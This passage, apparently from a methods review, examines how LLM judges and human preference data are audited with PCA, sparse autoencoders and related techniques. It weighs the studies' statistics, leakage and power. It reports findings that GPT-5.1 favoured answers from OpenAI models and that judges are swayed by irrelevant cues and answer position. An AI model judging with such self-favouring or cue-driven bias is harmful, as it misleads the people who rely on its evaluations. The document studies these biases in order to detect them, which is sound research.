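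Neither control tests the link to the outcome. To test it, the analyst can shuffle the verdicts among the texts and repeat the selection, naming and testing. Any significant findings after shuffling are false, so if they occur in more than about 5% of shuffled runs, the procedure has a flaw, such as including the same texts in both the training and the held-out data.

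## Audits of language models that act as judges

An auditor can list suspected biases, such as a preference for long answers, and test an LLM judge for each one. Wedgwood and colleagues instead looked for properties that nobody had listed. They collected judges' verdicts on thousands of pairs of answers, broke the differences between the answers' embeddings into components, and checked which components correlated with the verdicts.

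Most of this method comes from *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which adapted HypotheSAEs to study people's preferences. That study includes several checks that the study of judges lacks.

### Decomposing the difference between two answers

Two answers to the same question usually share a subject. Subtracting the second answer's embedding from the first's removes much of what they share, so the components can describe how the answers differ, for example that one refuses and the other complies. A positive value means the first answer has more of the property, and a negative value means the second does.

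Swapping the answers reverses every sign, so both ends of a component describe the same property. Each component therefore needs only one name, which removes one of PCA's disadvantages in naming tests. The SAE also has to allow negative values. Movva and colleagues removed the ReLU step because SAEs that used it learned two components for the same property, one for each answer.

An audit can detect a judge's preference for a property only if the answers being compared differ in that property. A judge that dislikes any mention of sustainability would look neutral on pairs where neither answer mentions it. Movva and colleagues call the ways in which answers differ *measurable preferences*, and the differences that predict the choice *expressed preferences*. In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the answers differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to respond. In Community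 Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and the answers differ more often in content, such as luxury or budget travel.

### Five methods and three judges

Wedgwood and colleagues combined PRISM, Community Alignment and votes from LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers. They kept only English prompts and the first turn of each conversation. They also removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, so the audit doesn't cover how the judges grade mathematics or factual questions. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each chose between the answers in the remaining 27,734 pairs.

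The study compared five ways of getting 32 components:

- PCA on the embedding differences.
- An SAE on the same differences, with 32 components and about 4 active per pair.
- A larger SAE with 128 components, from which a lasso regression selected the 32 that best predicted the judge's choices.
- A neural network trained to predict the judge's choices, with PCA on its last hidden layer.
- The same network, with an SAE on that layer.

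| Method | Nameable components, of 32 | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude | AUC, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SAE | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger SAE with lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Network with PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Network with SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The last three methods use the verdicts, so their components differ between judges and the table shows a range. The SAE has more named components than PCA, and its AUC is only 0.01 or 0.02 lower.

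The 138% improvement from the neural networks applies only to GPT-5.1. The same calculation gives about 113% for Claude and 100% for Gemini.

### Why the neural networks predict better

The AUC of 0.81 is roughly the performance of the network itself, and PCA contributed almost nothing to it. The analysis kept 32 principal components of the network's last hidden layer, which has 32 units, so PCA only rotated the layer.

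Wedgwood and colleagues conclude from the networks' lead that the relation between embedding differences and verdicts is strongly nonlinear. But the networks also had more information than the other methods. For each answer, they received the prompt's embedding, the answer's embedding, the coordinate-by-coordinate product of the two, and the absolute difference between them. They could therefore learn whether an answer fits its prompt, which the other methods can't measure directly. These inputs came to 6,144 numbers per answer, while the predictors for the first three methods had 32 per pair.

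Results on human choices suggest that these advantages are small. Movva and colleagues fitted linear predictors to each dataset separately. With all 1,536 coordinates of the embedding difference, the AUC was 0.712 on LMArena, 0.711 on Community Alignment and 0.674 on PRISM. With 32 SAE components, it was 0.700, 0.687 and 0.671, so reducing the embedding to 32 numbers lowered the AUC only slightly. Adding the prompt and its interactions with the answers raised the average AUC from 0.717 to 0.726. The largest reported gain was on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, where the AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

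If judges' verdicts behave like human choices, most of the networks' lead must come from something else. It may come from nonlinearity, or from the network having already seen many of the test pairs. Wedgwood and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the pairs, then made an 80/20 split to train and test the final logistic regression, but they don't state whether the two splits were the same. If the splits were independent, the network had been trained on the verdicts for about 80% of the final test pairs. For example, a network with an AUC of 0.84 on familiar pairs and 0.70 on new ones would score about 0.81 on that test set.

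Even if the splits were the same, the network's score may be slightly inflated because the researchers used the held-out pairs to decide when to stop training. They mention a plain logistic regression on the network's inputs, which would help separate the effect of the extra information from that of nonlinearity, but report no result for it. Until someone tests the network on pairs not used for training or for deciding when to stop, the 0.81 is weak evidence of how much the unsupervised methods miss.

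### What the count of nameable components shows

GPT-5.1 named each component from its five strongest pairs, and the name was then checked on 100 other strong pairs. If the checking model always picked an answer and the signs were evenly divided, it would need to get about two thirds of the pairs right for the name to pass.

This test doesn't show whether a name fits pairs where the component is weakly active, or whether it wrongly fits pairs where the component is inactive. The weak pairs matter because Wedgwood and colleagues estimate a judge's preference from every pair where the component is nonzero. HypotheSAEs uses a model to mark which answers fit the name before making the estimate, but Wedgwood and colleagues don't. Their estimate therefore describes the component, and it applies to the named concept only if the name is accurate.

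Movva and colleagues used a harder test, with 300 pairs drawn at random from all those where the component was nonzero. They measured fidelity as the correlation between the marks and the component's values. They applied the same procedure to PCA and to the 32 embedding coordinates with the highest variance. The table gives averages over seven preference datasets.

| Components | Mean fidelity | Passed, of 32 | Passed and distinct |
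|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Original coordinates | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| PCA | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The SAE's lead over PCA is nearly the same as in the judge study, so it is unlikely to result from one dataset or from testing only strong pairs. However, the original coordinates, with no decomposition, yielded about two thirds as many names as the SAE. Some of the SAE's 18 names in the judge study may therefore reflect how easy the test is. With 300 pairs, a name can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which would predict individual answers poorly.

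Neither study tested ICA, NMF, clustering or topic models. ICA's AUC should be almost the same as PCA's, but how many names it would produce is unknown. K-means could need two clusters for one property, because swapping the answers moves a pair to the opposite side of the origin. The SAE with ReLU likewise needed two components for one property.

Wedgwood and colleagues report no reruns. The lasso results suggest that the number of names may vary a good deal. It ranged from 7 to 17 depending on which judge's verdicts guided the selection, even though any two judges agreed on roughly 82% of pairs.

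Movva and colleagues reran their SAE on HH-RLHF, once with another seed and once with another embedding model, ModernBERT. They matched components by the similarity of their descriptions and found that most had a close counterpart with a new seed. They show five matches for each rerun but give no overall rate. One match between the two embedding models pairs a component described as refusing to give instructions for a harmful or rude act with one described as answering briefly and without specifics. Close matches are also easy to find on this dataset because many components concern refusals, vagueness or clarifying questions.

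### Measuring a preference at equal length

Long answers tend to differ from short ones in many ways, so a component for detailed advice might predict a verdict only because the judge likes length. Both studies therefore use a length-controlled change in win rate. For one component, the calculation in the judge study is:

1. Keep only the pairs where the component is nonzero.
2. Let D be 1 if the component is positive and 0 if it is negative, and let x be the standardised difference in word count.
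3. Fit the logistic regression Pr(first answer wins) = σ(α + βD + γx), where σ turns any number into a probability.
4. For each pair, calculate σ(α + β + γx) − σ(α + γx), the predicted effect of changing D from 0 to 1 while x stays the same.
5. Average these differences.

Suppose α is −0.3 and β is 0.6. For two answers with x = 0, the predicted chance of winning rises from 42.6% to 57.4%, or by about 15 points. If one answer is so much longer that γx is 2, the chance rises from 84.6% to 90.9%, or by about 6 points. The reported figure is the average increase over the pairs in the data, so it depends on how often length already decides the outcome.

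The regression adjusts for length only in a simple form and leaves out the other components. If answers that refuse also tend to mention being an AI, the estimated effect of each component can include the other's effect. The main text of the judge study describes the measure as holding other features constant, but the formula in its appendix doesn't. As with the Upworthy headlines, the measure also doesn't establish which property caused the choice.

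The order of the answers also complicates the results. The researchers randomised it, yet Claude chose the second answer in 61.2% of pairs, compared with 53.1% for GPT-5.1 and 52.1% for Gemini. Randomising keeps this position bias from favouring any property, but the bias can still make preferences look weaker. In the simplest model of the bias, Claude picks the second answer regardless of content in about 22% of pairs and has no position bias in the rest. All its measured content preferences would then shrink by about 22%, so an 18-point effect would appear as 14 points. For GPT-5.1, the reduction would be about 6%. Judging each pair in both orders would show where position decides the verdict, but Wedgwood and colleagues don't describe doing so.

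### What the judges preferred

The clearest findings concern refusals. On a component for fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests instead of refusing, the change in win rate was about six points lower for Claude and GPT-5.1 than for people. On a broader component for fulfilling potentially sensitive requests, it was about four points lower for Claude, while the other judges were closer to people. Position bias could account for some of Claude's differences, but it is too weak in GPT-5.1 to explain the six-point gap. Claude was the only judge with a negative effect for answers that express a personal stance without disclaimers about being an AI. Position bias can't explain that result, because shrinking an effect doesn't change its sign.

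All three judges favoured answers about concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. Both the judges and people preferred answers about emotions, empathy or spirituality to those about personal growth and resilience, but the judges' preference was stronger by at least seven points. These differences are harder to interpret than the refusal results because each concept's name combines several properties. For example, an answer can be concrete without being traditional.

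Wedgwood and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the pairs where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer and people didn't, the component for harmful requests was active. They think this explains some of the gap, but we would need to know how often the component is active in other pairs to judge that. With 4 of 32 components active per pair, the average component is active in 12.5% of pairs, but some are active much more often than others.

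A judge model isn't necessarily at fault when its preferences differ from people's. If it favours refusals more than LMArena's voters do, for example, the problem may be in their votes. When Movva and colleagues analysed those votes, they found that refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and many of the refused requests were for sexual or otherwise harmful content. They reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal component was strongest and trained a reward model (a model that learns to score answers from preferences) on the result. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its other scores barely changed.

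### Advice on law and academic life

In a second analysis, Wedgwood and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's choices with Reddit users' votes on 10,418 pairs of comments from two forums, one on legal advice and one on academia. On legal questions, GPT-5.1 tended not to choose automated comments that pointed to outside resources, while users seemed to rate them highly. It also chose comments that told people to call the police, file a lawsuit or use surveillance technology less often than users did, with differences of about 16 points on two such components. On academic questions, GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal comments, while users preferred short, informal ones.

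These results need checking, because GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of pairs. Random choices between two options would agree about half the time, so GPT-5.1 must have consistently opposed the votes. That could happen if Reddit users reward brevity and GPT-5.1 rewards detail, or if someone coded the winning comment as the losing one. Reversing the labels would give an agreement of about 70%, the same as in the combined dataset. Reddit users' apparent preference for automated comments is also surprising. Reading a few dozen pairs alongside their vote counts should show whether the labels are reversed.

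All these findings cover particular versions of three models under one prompt, and the Reddit results cover only GPT-5.1, so other judges may behave differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares four judges and finds a preference for longer answers in all but Skywork. It also notes that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences.

### Validation on human preferences

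Movva and colleagues checked their components in three ways, first by comparing them with a language model fine-tuned to predict people's choices from the full text. On average over five datasets, the SAE's components achieved 67% of that model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% on LMArena but 30% on HH-RLHF, so the components can miss much of what drives a choice.

A language model then checked whether the components matched the explanations that annotators had written for their choices in Community Alignment. In 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, the explanation matched at least one of the four active components, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive components. The gap suggests that the components often capture something people noticed. But the high rate for inactive components means that the names are broad enough to match many explanations by chance. The check also ignored direction,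 so a component for not mentioning technology counted as a match when an annotator liked that a response mentioned it.

Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 components that significantly predicted preferences. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The raters read the components' names but saw no lists from PCA or random components for comparison, so the ratings don't show that the SAE was needed to produce such a list.

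An analyst could also skip the embeddings and ask a language model to explain the choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes one such method, which turns preference data into written principles. Movva and colleagues compared an SAE with the prompting method on five datasets, taking the top ten preferences from each method per dataset. With a control for length, 43 of the SAE's 50 preferences were significant, compared with 28 of the prompting method's 50. When both lists were included in the same regression, 34 of the SAE's preferences and 21 of the prompting method's were significant.

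The SAE tended to find more specific preferences than the prompting method did. It found that LMArena voters favored unsafe answers and answers with headings and lists, and the prompting method missed both preferences. The prompting method did better on one safety dataset, where 8 of the preferences it found remained significant in the joint regression, compared with 4 of those the SAE found. Since each method found preferences that the other didn't, an auditor could reasonably run both.

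### Biases with names, inside the judge

PCA can work well when the auditor already knows which biases to look for, as Xu, Li and colleagues show in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026). They tested seven kinds of cue that shouldn't affect a score. They made altered versions of answers to 4,500 questions, for example by adding a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, claiming that a weaker model had written it, or changing its length. Seven judges scored every version from 1 to 10.

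Negative cues lowered the scores of all seven judges, by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Positive cues had much smaller effects on average, and praise from other reviewers even lowered scores from Llama 3.1 8B. In six of the seven groups, human raters found the answers about equally good with and without the cues. Xu and colleagues didn't run this check for claims about which model wrote the answer.

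They then looked for these biases in the activations of three open models. PCA on the raw activations didn't separate the altered answers from the originals, even though the components explained over 80% of the variance. So they subtracted the activation for each original answer from the activation for its altered version, using only cases where the score had moved by at least two points in the expected direction. For each kind of cue, they took the first principal component of these differences.

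That component was nearly the same as the average of the differences, with a cosine of at least 0.91, so PCA added little. PCA works here because the two versions of an answer differ in only one respect, unlike the answers in Wedgwood and colleagues' pairs.

Because Xu and colleagues had the judge's activations, they could also test whether a bias direction affects its scores. Adding the direction to the activations for unaltered answers reproduced the biased scores. Subtracting it from the activations for altered answers moved their scores back towards the originals. Random directions of the same length had effects at least ten times smaller. This shows that the direction can control the score but, as they acknowledge, not that the judge normally uses it to produce the bias.

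The bias directions also helped predict when a cue would lower a score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used for training, a linear predictor on these directions had an AUC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. Boosted decision trees with many more inputs reached 0.93 on validation data from familiar benchmarks but only 0.75 on the new ones. The simple linear method therefore did best on new benchmarks, as it did in the detection tests on other activations.

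The approach can't discover a bias that researchers haven't already listed, because they have to write the cue before they can find its direction. It also requires access to the model's activations, so Xu and colleagues could measure GPT-4.1's biases only from its scores.

*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tested small probes on the activations of 64 open judges. On pairs designed to mislead the judges, the probes agreed with people more often than the judges' verdicts did. This advantage largely disappeared on tasks where judges graded against a rubric and superficial features didn't predict the human labels. The study does not establish whether the judges used the information that the probes recovered.

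Two papers on reward models apply SAEs to activations. *SteerRM* (2026) uses ready-made SAEs to reduce known biases towards formatting and style without retraining the reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) trains classifiers to detect unstable preferences from SAE components and, for comparison, from raw activations. Its SAEs were trained on only about 16 million tokens. Ghosh and colleagues found that many components learned from that amount of data differed from those of a much longer run.

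### Other searches for unlisted biases

Some newer methods look for unknown biases without decomposing embeddings. *BiasScope* (2026) uses language models for the whole search and reports finding biases in judges from several model families and of various sizes. It also introduces JudgeBench-Pro, a harder set of test questions on which even strong judges often make mistakes.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) combines clustering with an experiment. It describes a procedure for finding influences on a language model's decisions that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning:

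1. Cluster the inputs and pick representatives of each cluster.
2. Have a language model propose concepts that might affect the decision.
3. For each concept, write one version of an input that makes the concept more prominent and one that removes it.
4. Discard concepts whose edits also change something else.
5. Test whether the decision changes between the two versions, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of concepts.
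6. Check whether the model gives the concept as a reason.

Here clustering only helps to choose examples, so it doesn't matter if the clusters are unstable or correspond to no single concept. The paired edits provide the causal evidence that the win-rate measure lacks. Such edits could also test concepts from an SAE or from ICA, for instance by adding a disclaimer to an answer and asking Claude for a new verdict. The procedure can still miss a bias if the language model never proposes it, whereas a decomposition of answer pairs can reveal a difference that nobody suggested.

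## Choosing and checking a method for an audit

An auditor who already has a concept in mind, such as apologies, can skip decomposition. A linear probe or a language model can mark which answers contain the concept, and the auditor can then look at the verdicts on pairs where only one answer contains it. The evidence for preferring a probe to an SAE comes from work on model activations, so extending it to text embeddings is a fairly safe inference.

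Each mark takes about 600 tokens, based on the costs Movva and colleagues report for HypotheSAEs and GPT-4o-mini's January 2025 price of $0.15 per million tokens. At that rate, marking both answers in all 27,734 pairs from Wedgwood and colleagues' judge study would cost about $5 per concept, if the answers are about as long as the excerpts from Congress. A probe saves money only when an audit covers dozens of concepts or millions of answers.

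Decomposition is for auditors who don't know what the judge rewards.

### Matching the method to the data

| Method | What would justify it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| K-means or BERTopic | single texts, each mostly about one subject | direct: BERTopic nearly matched HypotheSAEs on congressional bills, but had one significant finding on pairs of headlines |
| PCA | predicting verdicts from a few numbers, or comparing versions of an answer that differ in one respect | direct: it predicted judges' verdicts about as well as an SAE, but few of its components could be named |
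| ICA | a quick set of components that may be easier to name than PCA's | inference from word embeddings and language-model activations |
| NMF | non-negative data, such as word counts | inference from the mathematics |
| LDA | long texts whose vocabulary is itself of interest | mostly inference |
| SAE | unknown differences between answers, with many thousands of pairs | direct: it gave more names than PCA for both judges and people, but nobody compared it with ICA, NMF or clustering on these data |

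For pairs of answers, the SAE has the best direct evidence, mainly because few competing methods have been tried. ICA is the most informative baseline to add, and fitting it also gives the PCA scores. For single texts, k-means is the natural baseline.

### A fair comparison

No study discussed so far took all of the following steps, but each step addresses a problem in at least one of those studies.

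1. Divide the pairs into three parts, for fitting, choosing settings and testing. Keep pairs that share a prompt or an answer in the same part.
2. Fit the SAE and the baseline to the differences between the answers' embeddings, with the same number of components.
3. Name all the components using the same model, prompt and number of example pairs.
4. Have a second model mark which answer in each test pair fits each name better. Don't tell it which method produced the name or which answer the judge chose.
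5. Regress the verdicts on the marks, the difference in length and any other covariates, and correct for the number of names tested.
6. Repeat the analysis with new seeds and new samples.
7. Report what both methods found, then what only one of them found, with the same statistics for each.

The first step prevents an easily missed leak. Upworthy reused some headlines across experiments, so splitting the data by experiment would have put some headlines in both the training and the test data. Movva and colleagues therefore made sure no headline appeared in both and kept all excerpts from the same speech together. Judge audits have the same problem when a dataset contains several answers to each prompt.

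Small differences in the naming step can be mistaken for differences between methods. On 100 components from Yelp reviews, generating one candidate name instead of three lowered the average F1 by 0.04. Using 10 example texts instead of 20 lowered it by 0.03, while using 50 made no difference. Contrasting the most active texts with random ones, instead of strongly active texts with weakly active ones, left the F1 about the same but produced narrower names. These tests used only SAE components, so the best settings for PCA or ICA might differ.

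The number of components affects how specific the concepts are. Movva and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an SAE with 16 components learns a single component for any mention of price, while an SAE with 32 learns separate components for high and low prices. An auditor who wants both broad and narrow concepts can train two SAEs and pool their components. Movva and colleagues did this for the headlines with SAEs of 256 and 32 components, which improved prediction on the validation data. The baseline should then have the same total number of components as the pooled SAEs.

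It also helps to predict the verdicts from the raw embedding differences, as Movva and colleagues did with embeddings for their outcomes. If the marks predict the verdicts nearly as well as the raw differences do, there may be little left in the embeddings for a linear method to find. If they don't, comparing the stages shows whether to improve the components or the names.

### What the methods cost

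Movva and colleagues measured the time and the cost, at January 2025 prices, of generating 20 hypotheses from the speeches in Congress. The times include training the SAE on one graphics card.

| Method | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 3.0 | $0.19 |
| HypotheSAEs without label validation | 7.9 | $0.15 |
| HypotheSAEs | 18.1 | $1.29 |
| HypoGeniC | 575.4 | $11.02 |
| NLParam | 904.9 | $69.92 |

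HypoGeniC and NLParam cost far more, even on a sample of the speeches, because they use a language model to label their training texts for each candidate hypothesis.

The table seems to leave out the largest expense for the cheaper methods. HypotheSAEs without validation used almost no GPT-4o-mini tokens, so its $0.15 cost can't include marking the held-out excerpts. Marking 12,000 excerpts for 20 phrases takes 240,000 marks, which cost about $22 at the rates above. Every method that produces 20 phrases has this same expense, which makes the $1.10 difference in cost between HypotheSAEs and BERTopic unimportant. The judge's verdicts add to the cost of an audit, and their cost doubles if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

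Time and money are therefore poor reasons to choose one of clustering, PCA, ICA and a small SAE over another, or to skip reruns. Generating the hypotheses ten times with HypotheSAEs would have taken about three hours and $13. Time and money can be good reasons to rule out methods that mark every training text, since Movva and colleagues estimate that either of the two methods that do this would have needed over $500 and 78 hours for the 200,000 Yelp reviews.

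### How many pairs an audit needs

The number of pairs limits an audit more than the price does. Suppose a component is active in n pairs, with equal numbers of positive and negative values, and the judge picks the first answer about half the time. The difference in win rate between the two halves then has a variance of 2 × (1/4)/(n/2) = 1/n, so its standard error is 1/√n.

With 27,734 pairs and 4 of 32 components active in each, the average component is active in about 3,470 pairs, and the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. A Bonferroni correction for 32 tests requires a difference of 3.16 standard errors, or about 5.4 points. A true effect of 5.4 points would pass only half the time, and an effect would have to be about 6.8 points to have an 80% chance of passing.

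The two Reddit forums that Wedgwood and colleagues used supplied an average of about 5,200 pairs each. With that many pairs, the average component is active in 650 of them, and the threshold rises to about 12.4 points.

A gap between a judge and people on the same pairs needs a different threshold. The judge's choice minus the person's is zero when they agree and plus or minus one when they don't. If they disagree on a share d of pairs, the variance of the gap is roughly 4d/n. In the combined dataset d was about 0.3, so the threshold is 5.9 points. For a component of average activity, the six-point gaps on harmful requests would barely pass, and Claude's four-point gap on sensitive requests would not.

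On the legal forum, d was about 0.7. If that forum supplied half the Reddit pairs, the threshold is about 21 points, and the 16-point gaps that Wedgwood and colleagues describe would pass only for components active in at least a fifth of the pairs. These figures ignore the adjustment for length, but they are reason to treat the legal findings as leads to follow up.

More components make the problem worse. With 128 components and still 4 active per pair, the average component is active in 867 pairs, and the threshold for a win-rate difference in the full dataset rises from 5.4 to 12 points. A principal component has a nonzero value on every pair, which lowers the threshold to 1.9 points. But most of those values are close to zero, so the difference between the two halves also tends to be smaller.

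Running two methods costs little by comparison. Testing 64 names instead of 32 raises the threshold from 5.4 to 5.7 points.

### Controlling for topic and other covariates

A regression on the final marks can adjust for length or topic, but it can't recover a concept that the selection step has discarded. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* moves the adjustment into that step. It changes only the lasso regression that the HypotheSAEs method uses to select components.

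One version, the demeaned-reweighted lasso, is for concepts that matter in a small group of texts. Within each group, it subtracts the group's average from the component values and the outcome. It then weights each text by the inverse of its group's size and runs the lasso. This keeps large groups from dominating, but it assumes an effect has the same direction in every group.

The other version, the interaction lasso, allows the direction of a component's effect to change with the covariates. A judge might reward refusals when the request is harmful and penalise them when it is harmless, so that the average effect is close to zero. The interaction lasso adds the product of each component and each covariate to the regression, and it can select a component based on its own coefficient or that of one of its products. The drawback is that, with 128 components and three covariates, the regression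 has 515 columns instead of 128, and many of the products are almost always zero.

The paper tested both versions on summaries of congressional bills, arranged so that the true differences were known, with ten random seeds per setting. The F1 scores in the table measure how closely the texts matching each hypothesis agreed with the true categories. In the first setting, the relevant topics were rare in one of the two collections. In the second, the same subtopics switched collections after 2011.

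| Selection | Rare topics | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lasso | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Demeaned-reweighted lasso | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Interaction lasso | 0.21 | 0.58 |

Each version helped only with the problem it was designed for, so the auditor has to consider whether a reversal is plausible. A language model given sample texts with their covariates did much worse on the rare topics, with an F1 of 0.08.

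The evidence from real data is more limited. Two political researchers rated hypotheses about speeches in Congress, and two education researchers rated hypotheses about mathematics lessons. Hypotheses that only the demeaned-reweighted lasso found averaged 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.5 for those that only the ordinary lasso found. Each average covers five hypotheses. The political researchers also found that splitting the statistics by the covariate added less to the demeaned-reweighted lasso's hypotheses than to the ordinary lasso's.

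Nobody has tested either version on an LLM judge, and both work differently on pairs of answers. If the order of the answers is random, the average embedding difference within each topic is already close to zero, and the first answer wins about half the time, apart from position bias. Subtracting topic averages would therefore change almost nothing, so any benefit would have to come from the weights or the interactions.

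Subtracting averages does matter for differences in length, because longer answers may win more often. Both versions need categories, so the auditor would have to sort pairs into bins, such as "first answer much longer". The auditor could instead regress both the component values and the verdicts on the length difference and run the lasso on the residuals.

### Testing thousands of concepts at once

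A framework from economics, Carlson's (2025) *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, skips the selection step. It passes each text through a language model with a ready-made SAE and records whether each component is active on any token. It then tests every component for a difference between two groups of texts and names only those that pass. The components come from the model's activations rather than from text embeddings. Because the SAE is already trained, the method can work with a few hundred texts.

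With about 5,000 tests, a Bonferroni correction can make an analyst miss many real effects. Carlson instead limits the chance of making *k* or more false discoveries. If the chance of five or more is kept to 5%, an analyst who makes 17 discoveries can be fairly confident that at least 13 are real.

A bootstrap sets the threshold. It multiplies each text's deviation from the average by a random number from a bell curve, adds up the results for each component, and records the k-th largest total. After many repetitions, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the recorded totals. All the components of a text share the same random number, so the procedure accounts for components that tend to occur together. Further rounds can lower the threshold for components that haven't yet passed.

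Carlson reanalysed texts from four published experiments:

| Texts | Number of texts | Components tested | Discoveries, k = 1 | Discoveries, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Explanations after reading a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Guesses about a stranger's motives | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Work emails, with or without ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | not given | 128 |

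In the first experiment, the original researchers told some people that inflation came from pent-up demand. Their hand-coded category for that explanation became 37.8 points more common, and an SAE component for words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending" rose by nearly as much. The hand coding also showed fewer mentions of an energy crisis. No SAE component for energy fell, but several about the war between Russia and Ukraine did. The SAE results therefore reproduced the first finding and suggested a different reading of the second.

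The check on the names is weaker. Carlson counts a description as good if it correctly predicts whether the component is active for more than 75% of held-out texts. If a component is active on 5% of texts, a description that matches no texts would pass with 95% accuracy. Precision and recall, which Carlson defines but doesn't use in these applications, would reveal that such a description is useless. The email experiment also left only about 30 texts for this check, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

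An auditor could apply the framework to a judge by comparing how often each component is active in chosen and rejected answers, keeping the answers paired. This extension is untested and makes most sense with thousands of components. With 32, allowing up to four false discoveries would be too lenient, and the bootstrap might make few more discoveries than Bonferroni, which found 97 of the 106 in the first experiment.

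Carlson recommends a placebo test that suits any audit with many components. The analyst assigns texts to fake groups at random and runs the analysis with increasing values of k. If the analysis keeps producing more discoveries than k allows, k is too large. Carlson also argues that an analyst would struggle to get a desired result by switching between SAEs, because different SAEs learn similar components. The reruns described earlier give less reason for confidence, so it is safer to choose the SAE before looking at the verdicts.

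### Errors an auditor can catch

Duplicate components inflate the number of findings. Three of Carlson's discoveries in the work emails are about the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". Carlson groups descriptions with similar embeddings and shows only the best one from each group, with the group's size. Comparing the marks on the test pairs checks for duplicates more directly, because two differently worded names may apply to the same answers.

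Duplicates can also hide an effect. If the marks for two names have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient in a joint regression is about 2.3 times what it would be if the marks were uncorrelated. Both names may then fail the significance test even though either would pass alone. The auditor can merge them and refit the regression.

An effect can also appear only after adjusting for the other phrases. In Movva and colleagues' regression on the speeches, "discusses economic growth or growth rates" was significant, although speeches that fitted it were only one percentage point more likely to come from a Republican. Reporting the raw difference next to the adjusted one would alert readers to this.

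Names that restate the outcome are harder to spot with statistics because they predict it so well. The auditor can test a name by asking whether someone could edit an answer to add the property without simply making the answer better. "Includes a numbered list" passes this test, but "gives a more satisfying response" doesn't. The auditor should remove names that fail and rerun the regression, since a general name can absorb the effects of the specific ones.

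A true finding can disappear on a rerun. With the sample size above, a true effect of 5.4 points has only an even chance of being significant in any one sample. Suppose the estimated effect is 6 points in one sample and 3 in another independent sample of the same size, each with a standard error of 1.7. Only the first is significant, but the difference of 3 points has a standard error of 2.4, so the two results are compatible. Rerunning the SAE with a new seed on the same pairs shows whether the component depends on the seed, but testing whether the effect is real requires new pairs.
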